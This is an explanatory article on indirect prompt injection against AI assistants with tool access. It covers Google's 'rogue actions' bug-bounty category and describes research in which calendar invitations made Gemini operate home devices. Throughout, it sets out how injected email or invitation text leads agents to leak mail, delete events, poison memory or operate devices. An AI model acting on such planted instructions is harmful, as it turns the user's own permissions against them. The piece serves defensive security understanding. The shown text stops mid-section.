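# Prompt injection in AI assistants that control devices or read email, and the "rogue action" category

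## How text in an email can become an action

An AI assistant uses a language model to answer a user's questions and act through services the user has connected, such as an inbox, a calendar, or the lights and locks of a house. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts an instruction into text that the model will read, and the model acts on it as if it came from someone entitled to give it. The term dates from 2022, when most people doing this were manipulating chatbots they were using themselves. Assistants now have their users' permissions, so a stranger may be able to make one send an email or open a door by writing text that the model reads.

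Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, writing about its Atlas browser that December, called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In August 2026, OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, published a new list of the ten most serious risks for applications that use language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The list's compilers attribute the low number of incidents to security teams' efforts to hold attacks off. They may be right, but a shortage of interested attackers would produce the same low count.

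### One request, step by step

When a user asks an assistant what is in their inbox today, the model runs several times to produce the answer. Two developer guides, Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, describe nearly the same sequence.

1. The application assembles a block of text. It contains system instructions, which the developer wrote to set the assistant's purpose and limits, along with descriptions of the available tools and the user's question. A tool is a function that the assistant can call, such as reading the inbox, sending an email or operating a lock.
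2. The model reads the block and produces a request to fetch today's messages. It cannot open the inbox itself. Its output is only a structured piece of text with the name of a tool and the arguments to go with it.
3. Ordinary software receives that request and runs it, with the access the user granted when connecting the account.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation: senders, subject lines, the text of each message. Anthropic's format carries tool results inside a user message, in a block that marks them as results. In OpenAI's, the result is typically a string, which the model interprets as it needs to.
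5. The model reads everything again, from the system instructions to the newest email, and plans its next move. It might answer. It might also request the calendar, because somebody has written to rearrange a meeting.
6. If the model has requested another tool, the software runs it and the cycle starts over. If not, the application shows the user the finished answer.

A model's context is all the text it reads before it produces an output. When the model plans its next action, the context includes text from the developer, the user and whoever sent email that day, so anyone who knows the user's email address can add to it.

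An injected instruction takes effect while the model is planning. If the model treats the instruction as part of what the user wants, its next output is a tool request that serves the email's sender. The software then receives a well-formed request from the user's own session for something the user's account has permission to do. The request doesn't record whether the user or the email prompted it. The attacker only has to write an email, without stealing a password or exploiting a bug in the mail server.

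The repetition increases the risk because each pass sends the earlier conversation back to the model, so the injected text stays in its input for every later decision. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, point out that each planning cycle is another opportunity for malicious data to take over. An assistant with long-term memory may also store the instruction as a fact and act on it later in an unrelated conversation. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that harm can come from a combination of steps, each of which the assistant had authority to take. For example, an assistant may be allowed to read confidential messages and send mail, but it causes a breach if it mails a confidential message to a stranger.

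### Where the line between instruction and data disappears

A language model cannot distinguish its user's question from a stranger's email as reliably as a person can, because it receives both in one sequence of tokens (short fragments of text) and computes a likely continuation. Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that language models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they also follow instructions written by strangers. Díaz and colleagues write that current language models do not rigorously separate the developer's and user's instructions from outside content.

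Databases once had a similar weakness, and engineers fixed it. Suppose a shop's staff look up customers by surname. In an older design, the application pastes the surname into a command written in SQL, the language most databases use, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change what the command does. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the application sends the database a command with a gap for the surname and sends the surname separately. The database treats whatever fills the gap as a value to search for, so even if someone enters an entire SQL command, the database only looks for a customer with that surname.

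Willison chose the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the analogy has become dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent cure. A database treats instructions, which it carries out, differently from data, which it stores or compares. A language model only predicts the next token, so a prompt contains no such division for engineers to enforce. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection. Willison also says that nobody yet knows how to prevent these attacks with complete reliability, but the two differ over what the analogy leads people to hope for.

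Developers do label system instructions, user messages and tool results differently, and OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by how trusted their source is, which makes the models more robust to injected text in tool results. But this ranking is a learned preference, whereas the database's separation is a rule. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by its label.

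A blanket ban on acting on emails would not suit the product either. Users sometimes want an assistant to do what a message asks, such as accepting an invitation or sending a file to a colleague. Emails are quite often legitimate requests, unlike a customer's surname in a database, which is never meant as a command. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users against very broad instructions, such as reviewing all their email and taking whatever action is needed, because that latitude makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. The question about today's inbox only requires reading, so if the developer has built a check for unexpected actions, it could flag a request to send or unlock something.

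### Direct injection, indirect injection, jailbreaks and mistakes

In direct prompt injection, the user types the manipulating instruction. For example, a customer might try to get a shop's support bot to break its developer's rules, in which case the shop is the likely victim. The attack on the inbox request is an indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction is in content that the assistant reads on the user's behalf, such as an email, a calendar entry or a web page. The user has made an ordinary request and is the one harmed.

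Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect injection. They wrote that earlier researchers had assumed the attacker was the person typing. They demonstrated indirect attacks on Microsoft's GPT-4-based Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built. They sorted the possible results by threat rather than by technique, so that the scheme would still apply as techniques changed. Their categories are information theft, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service.

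Greshake and colleagues foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read messages, access personal data and send email, with no human involved at any point. They also foresaw email clients spreading an injection from one inbox to the next, like a computer worm. Such products were only just appearing at the time.

Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past a model's safety training so that it produces content its maker forbids. Willison (2024) insists that prompt injection is a different attack. He defines it as requiring an application that combines trusted text from a developer with untrusted text from somebody else, which a jailbreak does not need. The distinction matters because developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection. They think it means a chatbot embarrassing the company that made it, and they consider that the company's problem.

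The term "prompt injection" does not yet have a settled meaning, however. Pillar Security, a vendor, notes that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's report on the 2026 list also defines the term broadly, as any input, even a legitimate user's, that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Statistics about prompt injection may therefore include many cases that don't involve an email from a stranger.

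An assistant can also share sensitive information by mistake, with no attacker involved. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to email Mike about a project, and the assistant picks the wrong Mike and sends him sensitive information. The record of sent mail could look just like that of a successful attack. Díaz and colleagues count both as "rogue actions", a term they apply to any unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour by an agent, although Google's reward rules for outside researchers define the category more narrowly. Asking the user which Mike they meant solves the mistake, but it does little against an attacker who can rewrite the malicious message and try again.

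### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for the underlying pattern long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing file.

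Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. It did, so the debugging output replaced the billing records, and the user had used the compiler's authority just by supplying a file name.

Hardy concluded that the compiler failed because it ran with authority from two sources, its own and that of the person who invoked it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. No single line of its code was wrong. Hardy proposed using a capability, an object that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The user must then give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who has none for the billing file cannot supply one.

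An assistant that reads email is a deputy in the same sense. It holds the user's authority over the inbox and the front door, and it can use that authority for a sender who has none. Chu reviewed 116 papers on the security of AI agents and traced every surveyed attack on tool use to a single cause of this type, "principal trust inversion" (a principal is a party an agent acts for). Because one person did all the sorting, there is some doubt that this cause applies to every attack, but the pattern fits the inbox case well.

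Hardy's compiler ran fixed code, so engineers could find where two authorities mixed and separate them. But David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", since the confusion arises in how the model handles text and no patch removes it. The resulting advice is to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what they can reach. David C passes on the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, and researchers at Google and ETH Zurich have published designs that enforce limits outside the model. For some uses the remaining risk may be too high, and David C thinks a language model may then be the wrong tool.

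### What the permissions add

Take one email with an injected instruction, keep its wording fixed, and change only the assistant that reads it.

An assistant that can only read the inbox and answer on screen can still give the user a false answer. It might leave out a message, distort one, or recommend a fraudulent website. The user still decides whether to act on the answer, but this gives limited protection because the answer can influence that decision. In tests with simulated users, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, found that a provider could raise the share of users who approved its product by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on the test environment. The provider controlled only the text about its own product and gained no extra permissions or private data.

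If the assistant can send email, the same message might make it leak private correspondence by forwarding it, or write to the user's contacts in the user's name. These emails would come from the user's real account, and some recipients may have assistants that could be attacked the same way.

If an assistant that reads email also controls a smart lock, an instruction hidden in a message can unlock a house. A user can apologise for a misdirected email, and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but a burglary cannot be undone. Díaz and colleagues include physical safety among the dangers and give medical devices as another example of what an assistant might adjust. They say that, in general, the potential impact of a rogue action scales with the agent's authorised capabilities and its access to tools.

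All three products could use the same model, and it could follow the email's instructions equally often in each. David C suggests estimating the damage in advance by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools and asking what the worst result would be. This test is pessimistic because it ignores every attack that fails, but a developer can carry it out without knowing anything about the model.

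Developers often give an assistant more power than its task needs, which OWASP calls excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list. Its main causes are too many functions, too many permissions and too much freedom to act without a check. An assistant that only answers questions about today's inbox doesn't need a tool that deletes messages or unlocks a door.

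OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the assistant to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. The employer knows that some customers will lie, so it trains the employee and also uses software to cap refunds, which limits the loss from any one successful lie.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the three abilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An assistant with all three can follow a stranger's instructions to fetch private data and send it to them. Removing any one prevents the theft, because the assistant then has no private data to steal, never reads the attacker's instructions, or cannot send the data out.

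An email account can supply the whole trifecta, because the messages are private, anybody can write to the address, and the send function can carry information out. Other outgoing channels are often harder to spot. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click may leak information. Users can also assemble the trifecta by accident when they connect tools from several suppliers to one assistant through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. Each tool may be reasonable by itself, and no supplier can see the combination.

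Vendors' repairs support this analysis. Willison lists fourteen products in which he had seen this type of attack, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. He says that the vendors fixed almost all of the cases promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Such a repair works even if the model fails to recognise the attack and follows the injected instruction, because the data can no longer leave by that route.

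The trifecta describes information theft, but an attack through a device command needs only untrusted content and a powerful tool. OpenAI covers both cases with a more general scheme from software security, in which an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). When the sink is an outgoing message, the attacker gains something only if the assistant also has information worth sending. When the sink is a lock or a heater, the harm is done as soon as the tool runs, and no data has to reach the attacker. An assistant with no private files and no way to contact anyone could still unlock the door for a person standing outside. Blocking outgoing communication, the usual fix for leaks, would not prevent this. The developer has to keep untrusted text away from the tool that controls the lock, or have the software ask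 the user before unlocking it.

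## Google's "rogue actions" category and what it pays for

In October 2025 Google opened a vulnerability reward program, or bug bounty, for its AI products. The program pays outsiders who find and report security flaws. Google put "rogue actions" at the top of its reward table and gave the example of an attack that makes Google Home unlock a door. Its security engineers had used the phrase much more broadly in May, so someone who reads both documents can easily misjudge what Google will pay for.

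### Three meanings of one phrase

The May paper by Díaz and colleagues has the broadest definition, which covers accidents as well as attacks. Its examples of accidents include the email to the wrong Mike and an agent that misreads the buttons or forms on a complicated website and buys something. Because a policy violation is enough to qualify, the definition would even cover an agent that did what its user wanted, if the rules forbade it.

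Google's Secure AI Framework, the company's public guidance on AI security, defines the term a little more narrowly. The *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire based on the framework, defines a rogue action as an operation that an agent executes through its tools and that is "not aligned with the user's intent". The cause may be accidental, such as a reasoning error, or malicious, such as an indirect prompt injection. An insulting answer on the screen would not count, since the agent has only produced text, and a forbidden operation would not count if the user asked for it.

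The reward rules are much narrower. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes them as requiring "a clear security impact" from an attack that changes something in a victim's account or data. The accidental purchase is a rogue action in both the paper and the framework, but reporting it would not earn a reward because it involved no attack.

The difference makes sense given what each document is for. A developer has to prevent unwanted purchases whether a mistake or an attack causes them, and asking the user first helps with both. Through its reward program, Google pays for information about vulnerabilities that an attacker could use. If it paid for every unintended action, it would mostly receive reports of model errors.

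### The reward table

Google counts an issue as AI-related if interaction with a language model or another generative AI system is integral to the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. People who report a flaw must verify it themselves and demonstrate a clear threat in plain language.

Rewards depend on the type of harm and the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes three product tiers. The flagship tier has the highest rewards and covers the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, including Gmail and Calendar, so an assistant that reads Gmail belongs there. The standard tier covers AI Studio (where developers try out Google's models), Jules (a coding agent) and the less central Workspace applications. The last tier covers most other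 AI features in Google products.

Google has eight categories of harm, labelled S1, S2 and A1 to A6. These are the five that pay most:

| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions (S1) | Changes a victim's account or data, with clear security impact | $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones |
| Sensitive data exfiltration (S2) | Obtains a victim's sensitive information without the victim's approval | $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others |
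| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code on a Google-branded page that other users see, with no warning that a user wrote it | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Makes a lasting change to a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |

Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists a maximum reward of $5,000 each for phishing enablement and model theft, and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists the same maximum for context manipulation. Google pays less for the remaining categories, which include unauthorised use of server-side features and attacks that persistently deny the service to another user. The smallest reward, $100, is for denial of service in a standard product, according to VPNHub.

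If a stranger's email plants an instruction in an assistant's long-term memory and nothing else happens, the report would seem to belong under context manipulation, which pays up to $5,000. If the assistant later acts on the instruction and unlocks a door, the maximum rises to $20,000. A researcher who manages to plant an instruction therefore has good reason, before reporting the flaw, to test whether the assistant will act on it.

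The highest base reward is $20,000. Google also applies the multipliers for report quality and novelty from its general reward program, which can raise a single payment to $30,000. Many headlines gave $30,000 as the top reward, and Infosecurity Magazine's opening line incorrectly calls it a base reward. In early 2025, Google's general rules multiplied the reward by 1.5 for an exceptional report, which had to include both a root cause analysis and a proposed patch or effective mitigation. A poor report earned half the normal amount. On that scale, a report of an attack that unlocks a door could earn $10,000 or $30,000, depending on its quality.

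The rewards in Google's general rules also help show how serious it considers a rogue action. Google offered $20,000 for an attack that runs code in a victim's browser on its most sensitive sites, and $101,010 for one that runs code on the servers behind those sites. The top reward for a rogue action is similar to that for the browser attack, which takes over one person's logged-in session, and well below that for the server attack, which could affect everyone.

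### The unlocked door and the emailed inbox

Google's table gives an attack that makes Google Home unlock a door as its example of a rogue action. Its example of sensitive data exfiltration is an attack that makes an assistant summarise a victim's email and send the summary to the attacker. Press accounts of the launch often grouped the two examples together. NoypiGeeks put both under "rogue actions", and OODA Loop did much the same. The maximum rewards for the two categories differ by $5,000 for a flagship product, before any multiplier, but both are $15,000 for a standard product.

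The journalists' mistake is understandable, because to send the summary, the assistant has to use its email tool in a way the user never intended, which is plainly a rogue action in the Secure AI Framework's sense. Díaz and colleagues also let rogue actions and data disclosure overlap. Their first example of a rogue action caused by an attacker is an agent that a malicious email manipulates into leaking user data. They then list sensitive data disclosure as a separate risk, and say that attackers often cause it by exploiting the agent's actions.

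The categories overlap because "rogue action" describes what the assistant did, while "data exfiltration" describes what the attacker learned. The emailed summary is both an unwanted action and a leak. Opening a lock reveals nothing private to the attacker, so it is only a rogue action. An assistant can also leak information without using a tool to send it, if it puts private details into an answer that the application displays insecurely.

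It seems sensible to base payment on what harms the victim. Sending the summary changes the victim's account, if only by adding a message to the sent folder, but the harm is that a stranger has read their email. When an attack deletes a file or opens a lock, the change itself is the harm.

Some cases would still be hard to place. Suppose an attack makes an assistant change the sharing settings on a private document so that a stranger can open it. This both alters the victim's account and exposes the victim's data, and a researcher would presumably argue for the category that pays $20,000. SecurityWeek reports that one panel now reviews every reward and will issue the highest amount possible across the security and abuse tables. That promise doesn't strictly settle a choice between two security categories, but it suggests the panel would lean towards the higher reward.

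### Why a jailbreak earns nothing

SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are outside the program, but TechRadar lists prompt injections among the flaws it covers. Both of Google's leading examples are prompt injections, so the exclusion can't apply to all prompt injections. Google most likely pays for particular outcomes, whatever technique produced them. A report of injected text that opens a door would qualify because of that outcome. When injected text only makes a model write something unwanted, Google treats the result as a content issue, and it does not think a reward program is the right way to handle those.

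This also explains why direct injection rarely qualifies. The person typing can already use all of the assistant's permissions, so they gain nothing by tricking it into deleting their own calendar. A direct injection that extracted another customer's data would be different because it would harm someone else.

Google's engineers explained their reluctance to pay for jailbreaks after the first year of AI rewards. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave three reasons:

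- A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess.
- Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same one.
- Any given model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so complete mitigation may be infeasible.

They added that jailbreaks do real harm, and that researchers kept asking Google to include them. Instead, Google planned to give some researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to find objective ways of classifying their impact. The new rules, published ten months later, still excluded jailbreaks.

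An alignment issue, in which a model behaves in a way its developers did not want, may involve no attacker. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs people with concerns about content to the feedback function inside each product. This function records details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. An outside bug report may lack those details, and engineers cannot patch one bad answer as they would a faulty line of code.

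These are reasonable grounds for excluding jailbreaks, but two of them also apply to indirect injection. An attacker can word an instruction to unlock a door in as many ways as a jailbreak, and two reports with different wording may or may not describe the same flaw. If endless variants were enough to disqualify a report, Google's own example of a rogue action would not qualify, so the reason for paying for these reports must be something else.

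### The case for calling these outcomes vulnerabilities

Google's general program covers design or implementation issues that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the data, and integrity means that only authorised people can change it. Emailing a user's inbox to someone unauthorised breaches confidentiality. Deleting a calendar without authorisation breaches integrity, and so does opening a lock, if the meaning of "data" is stretched slightly. Both definitions apply whether the faulty component is a database or a language model.

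The person harmed is also someone other than the attacker. A user who coaxes an assistant into swearing has chosen what happens in their own session. But if a user asks for a summary of the day's email and the assistant opens their front door, they didn't choose that outcome and could have avoided it only by giving up the product.

The attacker has also crossed a permission boundary. Anyone may send a message to a Gmail address, but this doesn't give the sender the right to delete the recipient's appointments. Google has long treated this type of trick as a security flaw when it happens in a browser, and its general rules list cross-site request forgery among the common qualifying bugs. In that attack, a malicious web page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The site accepts the request because it arrives with the visitor's credentials,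 although the attacker never learns the password. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, with a browser in place of the compiler. An assistant that acts on a stranger's email has the same fault.

Reproducibility is a weaker point in the argument. Conventional flaws tend to work every time, whereas a language model can respond differently to the same input. Brown and Jaycox describe reports that Google's staff could not reproduce even with a clear video of the bad behaviour. They could not tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the behaviour happened only about once in a hundred attempts.

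For a rogue action, one success in a hundred may be enough. If an attacker can make a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A low success rate makes a report harder to verify, but it doesn't make the product safe. Google needs evidence that the outcome recurs at some measurable rate. A state change helps because staff can check whether an event was deleted or a door was unlocked, while whether an answer was offensive is more a matter of opinion.

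Most important, Google can prevent these outcomes without fixing the model. It can withdraw a permission, or have ordinary software ask the user before an irreversible action, as Díaz and colleagues recommend. One such change can block an action however the instruction that triggers it is worded. This at least partly answers the objection about infinite variants. It also gives the panel a way to recognise duplicates, because two reports that need the same repair are arguably one flaw. Jailbreaks that produce only text can't be blocked in a comparable way, except by filters that must themselves judge the text.

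The best argument against the classification comes from Google's earlier rules. Until October 2025, Google handled AI reports in its program for abuse risks. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a security vulnerability is a loophole that requires a fix, while an abuse risk is often inherent to a product feature, which Google should protect from large-scale misuse without necessarily disabling it. An assistant that reads email and operates a lock fits the description of an abuse risk fairly well, because users want it to do both and the weakness is a side effect of how language models process text.

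That argument works for the model's general tendency to follow instructions in text, a limitation nobody knows how to remove. It is less convincing for the unlocked door. Google can stop a stranger's email from triggering the unlock while still letting users unlock the door by asking the assistant, so the missing check between the email and the lock is a vulnerability in the product.

### Three invented reports

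Three invented reports show where the boundary falls. In the first, a stranger's email causes a Gmail assistant to insult the user in its summary. The user is a victim, since the attacker has influenced an answer meant for them. But the assistant has changed nothing in the account and revealed nothing to the attacker, so Google would almost certainly class this as a content issue and direct the researcher to the feedback function. It would do the same if the user had provoked the insult deliberately. Díaz and colleagues' definition of a rogue action is broad enough to include the insult, but meeting that definition does not mean that Google will pay for the report.

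In the second report, a stranger's email causes the assistant to delete an event from the user's calendar when the user asks about their day. The attacker has changed the victim's data without permission, so only the "clear security impact" remains to be shown. That impact depends on the event, since deleting a hospital appointment could do real harm but deleting a lunch would be a nuisance.

Google has published two conflicting statements about how it judges impact. *Our Rewards Philosophy* says the panel starts from the most dangerous attack scenario it can come up with, and here the same flaw might erase a whole calendar. The general rules, in their section on report quality, say that Google judges the actual reported impact rather than a potential one, which here is the one lost event. The report should probably qualify because the attacker has damaged the integrity of the user's data,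 but the general rules allow a downgrade for minor impact, so the researcher isn't guaranteed $20,000. If the assistant had deleted the event because it misunderstood the user, Google would not pay a reward, since there would be no attack.

In the third report, text from a stranger causes the assistant to open the user's front door after the user asks a routine question. This is Google's own example, and it meets every condition. The victim did not want the door open, the attacker had no authority over it, and an open door has an obvious security impact. The report would not qualify if the homeowner had typed the instruction. Researchers had already used calendar invitations to make Gemini operate shutters and lights, so the scenario was plausible. The panel might pay less if the door opened only after the user had approved several prompts, because Google's general rules reduce rewards for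 attacks that require significant interaction by the victim.

### From the 2023 criteria to the 2025 payments

Google first offered rewards for flaws in generative AI on 26 October 2023. In *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, Richardson and Hansen (2023) gave the usual reason for a bug bounty, that outside researchers often find the biggest flaws. The first criteria, which Google (2023) published the same day, already contained the main idea of the later "rogue actions" category. They covered prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the state of the victim's account or assets, as well as injections into tools whose responses were used to make decisions that directly affected victims. The criteria excluded jailbreaks and false statements in the user's own session.

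The 2023 criteria grouped reports mainly by technique, with headings such as prompt attacks and training data extraction, while the 2025 table groups them by what the attacker achieves. As TechRadar quotes it, the 2025 definition of a rogue action no longer requires the injection to be invisible, but it does require a clear security impact. An attack that deleted a trivial calendar event would have qualified more easily under the older wording, though one that the victim could see happening, such as lights going off, might qualify more easily under the newer one.

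The maximum reward also rose by about 50%, to $20,000. In early 2025, the abuse program paid between $100 and $13,337. TechRadar reports that Google's managers admitted the scope of AI rewards had not always been clear, and gave this as a reason for the separate program.

In the first year, researchers sent Google more than 140 reports about its generative AI products. Brown and Jaycox say that about one in six led a product team to add a mitigation, a rate similar to that across Google's reward programs. That is roughly 23 mitigations, for a little over $50,000 in rewards. The similar rate is mild evidence that AI reports were no more frivolous than other kinds, though the strict scope will have helped keep the rate up.

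By 6 October 2025 the total had passed $430,000, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn. Most of the increase seems to have come from a single invitation-only event in Tokyo that April, Google's first dedicated to AI. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that researchers there filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000. That sum and the first year's $50,000 add up to slightly more than $430,000, so Google may have counted some of the Tokyo rewards elsewhere. Invited specialists apparently earned far more in a few days than open submissions did in a year, so the $430,000 is a poor guide to how often ordinary bug hunters were finding serious AI flaws.

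SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* puts the AI program's total for the year at over $890,000, about 5% of everything Google paid. If Google counted this total in the same way as the earlier one, it paid around half a million dollars for AI flaws in the last three months of 2025, more than in the previous two years together. The higher rewards may explain some of this increase, as may another invitation-only event, held in Mexico City that October, which included AI among its targets. These totals cover every category, so they do not show how much went to rogue actions.

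On 1 October 2026, Google paused part of a different bug bounty program, which rewards reports of flaws in its open-source software. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, attributes the pause to a flood of automated submissions, most of them invalid. The pause applies only to reports of product vulnerabilities, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Researchers can still report supply-chain flaws, and Google expects to give an update in the first quarter of 2027. In the same month, Google quadrupled the base rewards for memory safety flaws in Chrome after earlier cuts, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*.

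The AI program was still taking reports that October. Poireault notes that Google directs reports of flaws in open-source projects to that program if the projects are closely linked to its AI products. He also notes that Google encouraged bug hunters affected by the pause to try its other programs, so some of the automated submissions may move to those programs.

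## Calendar invitations that made Gemini operate home devices

In February 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed Google that a calendar invitation could make its Gemini assistant open windows, start a boiler and switch on lights. This was more than seven months before Google gave an unlocked door as its example of a rogue action. Their 2025 paper, *Invitation Is All You Need!*, describes 14 attack scenarios against three Gemini products: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. The attacker needs to know only the victim's email address, and shares an item such as an invitation, an email or a document with them. The researchers attacked only their own accounts, so the effects were limited to their own files and premises.

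They sorted the scenarios into five classes and rated the risk of each scenario.

| Class | What the injected text brings about | Scenarios, with the researchers' risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Bad answers within one conversation | Offensive content (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Bad answers in later conversations too | Disinformation (low) |
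| Tool misuse | An action in the service that supplied the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | An action in a different Google service | Opening windows (critical), starting a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | An action through another app on the phone | Video-streaming the user (critical), leaking emails (critical), an email worm (critical), leaking meeting titles (very high), locating the user (high), downloading a file (medium) |

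The researchers say in the abstract that they demonstrated all 14 scenarios, and they say they sent Google videos of them all. But the body of the paper describes only 11 demonstrations, including the three home scenarios. For disinformation, the researchers rely on someone else's earlier work, and they present phishing and the worm as things an attacker could do.

Under Google's later reward rules, the home and calendar scenarios could count as rogue actions, the leaked emails would count as data exfiltration, and offensive content and spam would probably earn no reward.

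Greshake and colleagues had attacked Bing Chat two years earlier, so TechRadar's *Not so smart anymore* overstated when it suggested that the Gemini attack might be the first known real-world example of a successful prompt injection attack. The Gemini attack was newer in that the injected text moved things in a building.

### From an invitation to a running boiler

The attacker sends an invitation, and Google Calendar adds the event to the victim's calendar. When the victim later asks Gemini what is coming up, Gemini fetches the events, and the attacker's text enters its context along with them. The victim then makes an ordinary reply, such as thanking the assistant, and Gemini operates a home device even though the victim never mentioned the house.

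Gemini had some internal barriers against this. One model, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns tasks to specialised agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and other services. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent keeps its own context private and returns only its output. But the calendar agent's output has to include text from the calendar, some of which a stranger wrote. The orchestrator reads that text and has authority over every other agent, so the text could influence what happened in Google Home despite the separation between agents. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

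Users let Gemini control their home devices by connecting Google Home to the Gemini mobile app. According to Google's help page, Gemini can then control the same homes and devices as the user's account, including any that the user adds later or that other people share with the account. For example, if someone connects the two to dim a lamp and buys a smart heater the following year, Gemini can also control the heater.

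Calendar settings affect whether the invitation arrives. Users can let Google Calendar add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have responded by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default, but give no figures for how many use each setting. They also note that Google warns users who choose the known-senders option that senders may learn they are not in the user's contacts, which could put some users off. A stricter setting would do little against a spouse, a boss or a former friend, whom Nassi and colleagues take seriously as possible attackers.

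### No public demonstration on a lock

The researchers did not unlock a door, and they mention doing so only as something a burglar might want. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly shown a prompt injection making any assistant unlock one.

One reason is that Google does not let Gemini unlock doors from its mobile app. The paper lists locks among the devices that Gemini's Google Home agent can control, but Google's documentation restricts what Gemini can do with them. Willison (2024), in *1st November 2024*, quoted the notice that accompanied the feature, which said that Gemini could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. That was almost four months before the researchers contacted Google. In April 2026 Google's help page still excluded unlocking a door, as well as any security action that needs a PIN. For unsupported actions, Gemini sends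 the user to the Google Home app. If ordinary software enforces this exclusion, injected text cannot override it.

The exclusion did not cover every Google assistant. In the Google support forum thread *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, community specialist moralesvicente told a Pixel Watch owner that Gemini blocks unlocking doors and garage doors but that the older Google Assistant still supported both. The unlocked door in Google's reward table could therefore describe a different assistant, or a case where someone gets around the exclusion.

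The lack of a public demonstration is also only weak evidence that locks are safe, because careful researchers avoid the experiment. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, describes a test home with both dummy devices and real ones, such as a smart light. The researchers left out critical devices to reduce the risk.

There is some doubt about whether Gemini opened windows or shutters. The paper says that it opened the windows of an apartment, but some press accounts describe shutters. Google's help page lists curtains, blinds and shutters but not windows, though it says that it names only some common devices. The difference affects the risk of burglary, because a burglar can see into a room when the shutter is raised but still has to get through the glass.

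### Scoring the open window

Nassi and colleagues adapted their risk assessment method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. They grade each scenario for impact and likelihood, then use a matrix to combine the two grades into a risk rating.

For impact, the researchers grade four kinds of harm from negligible to critical and keep the highest. They grade the open window as follows:

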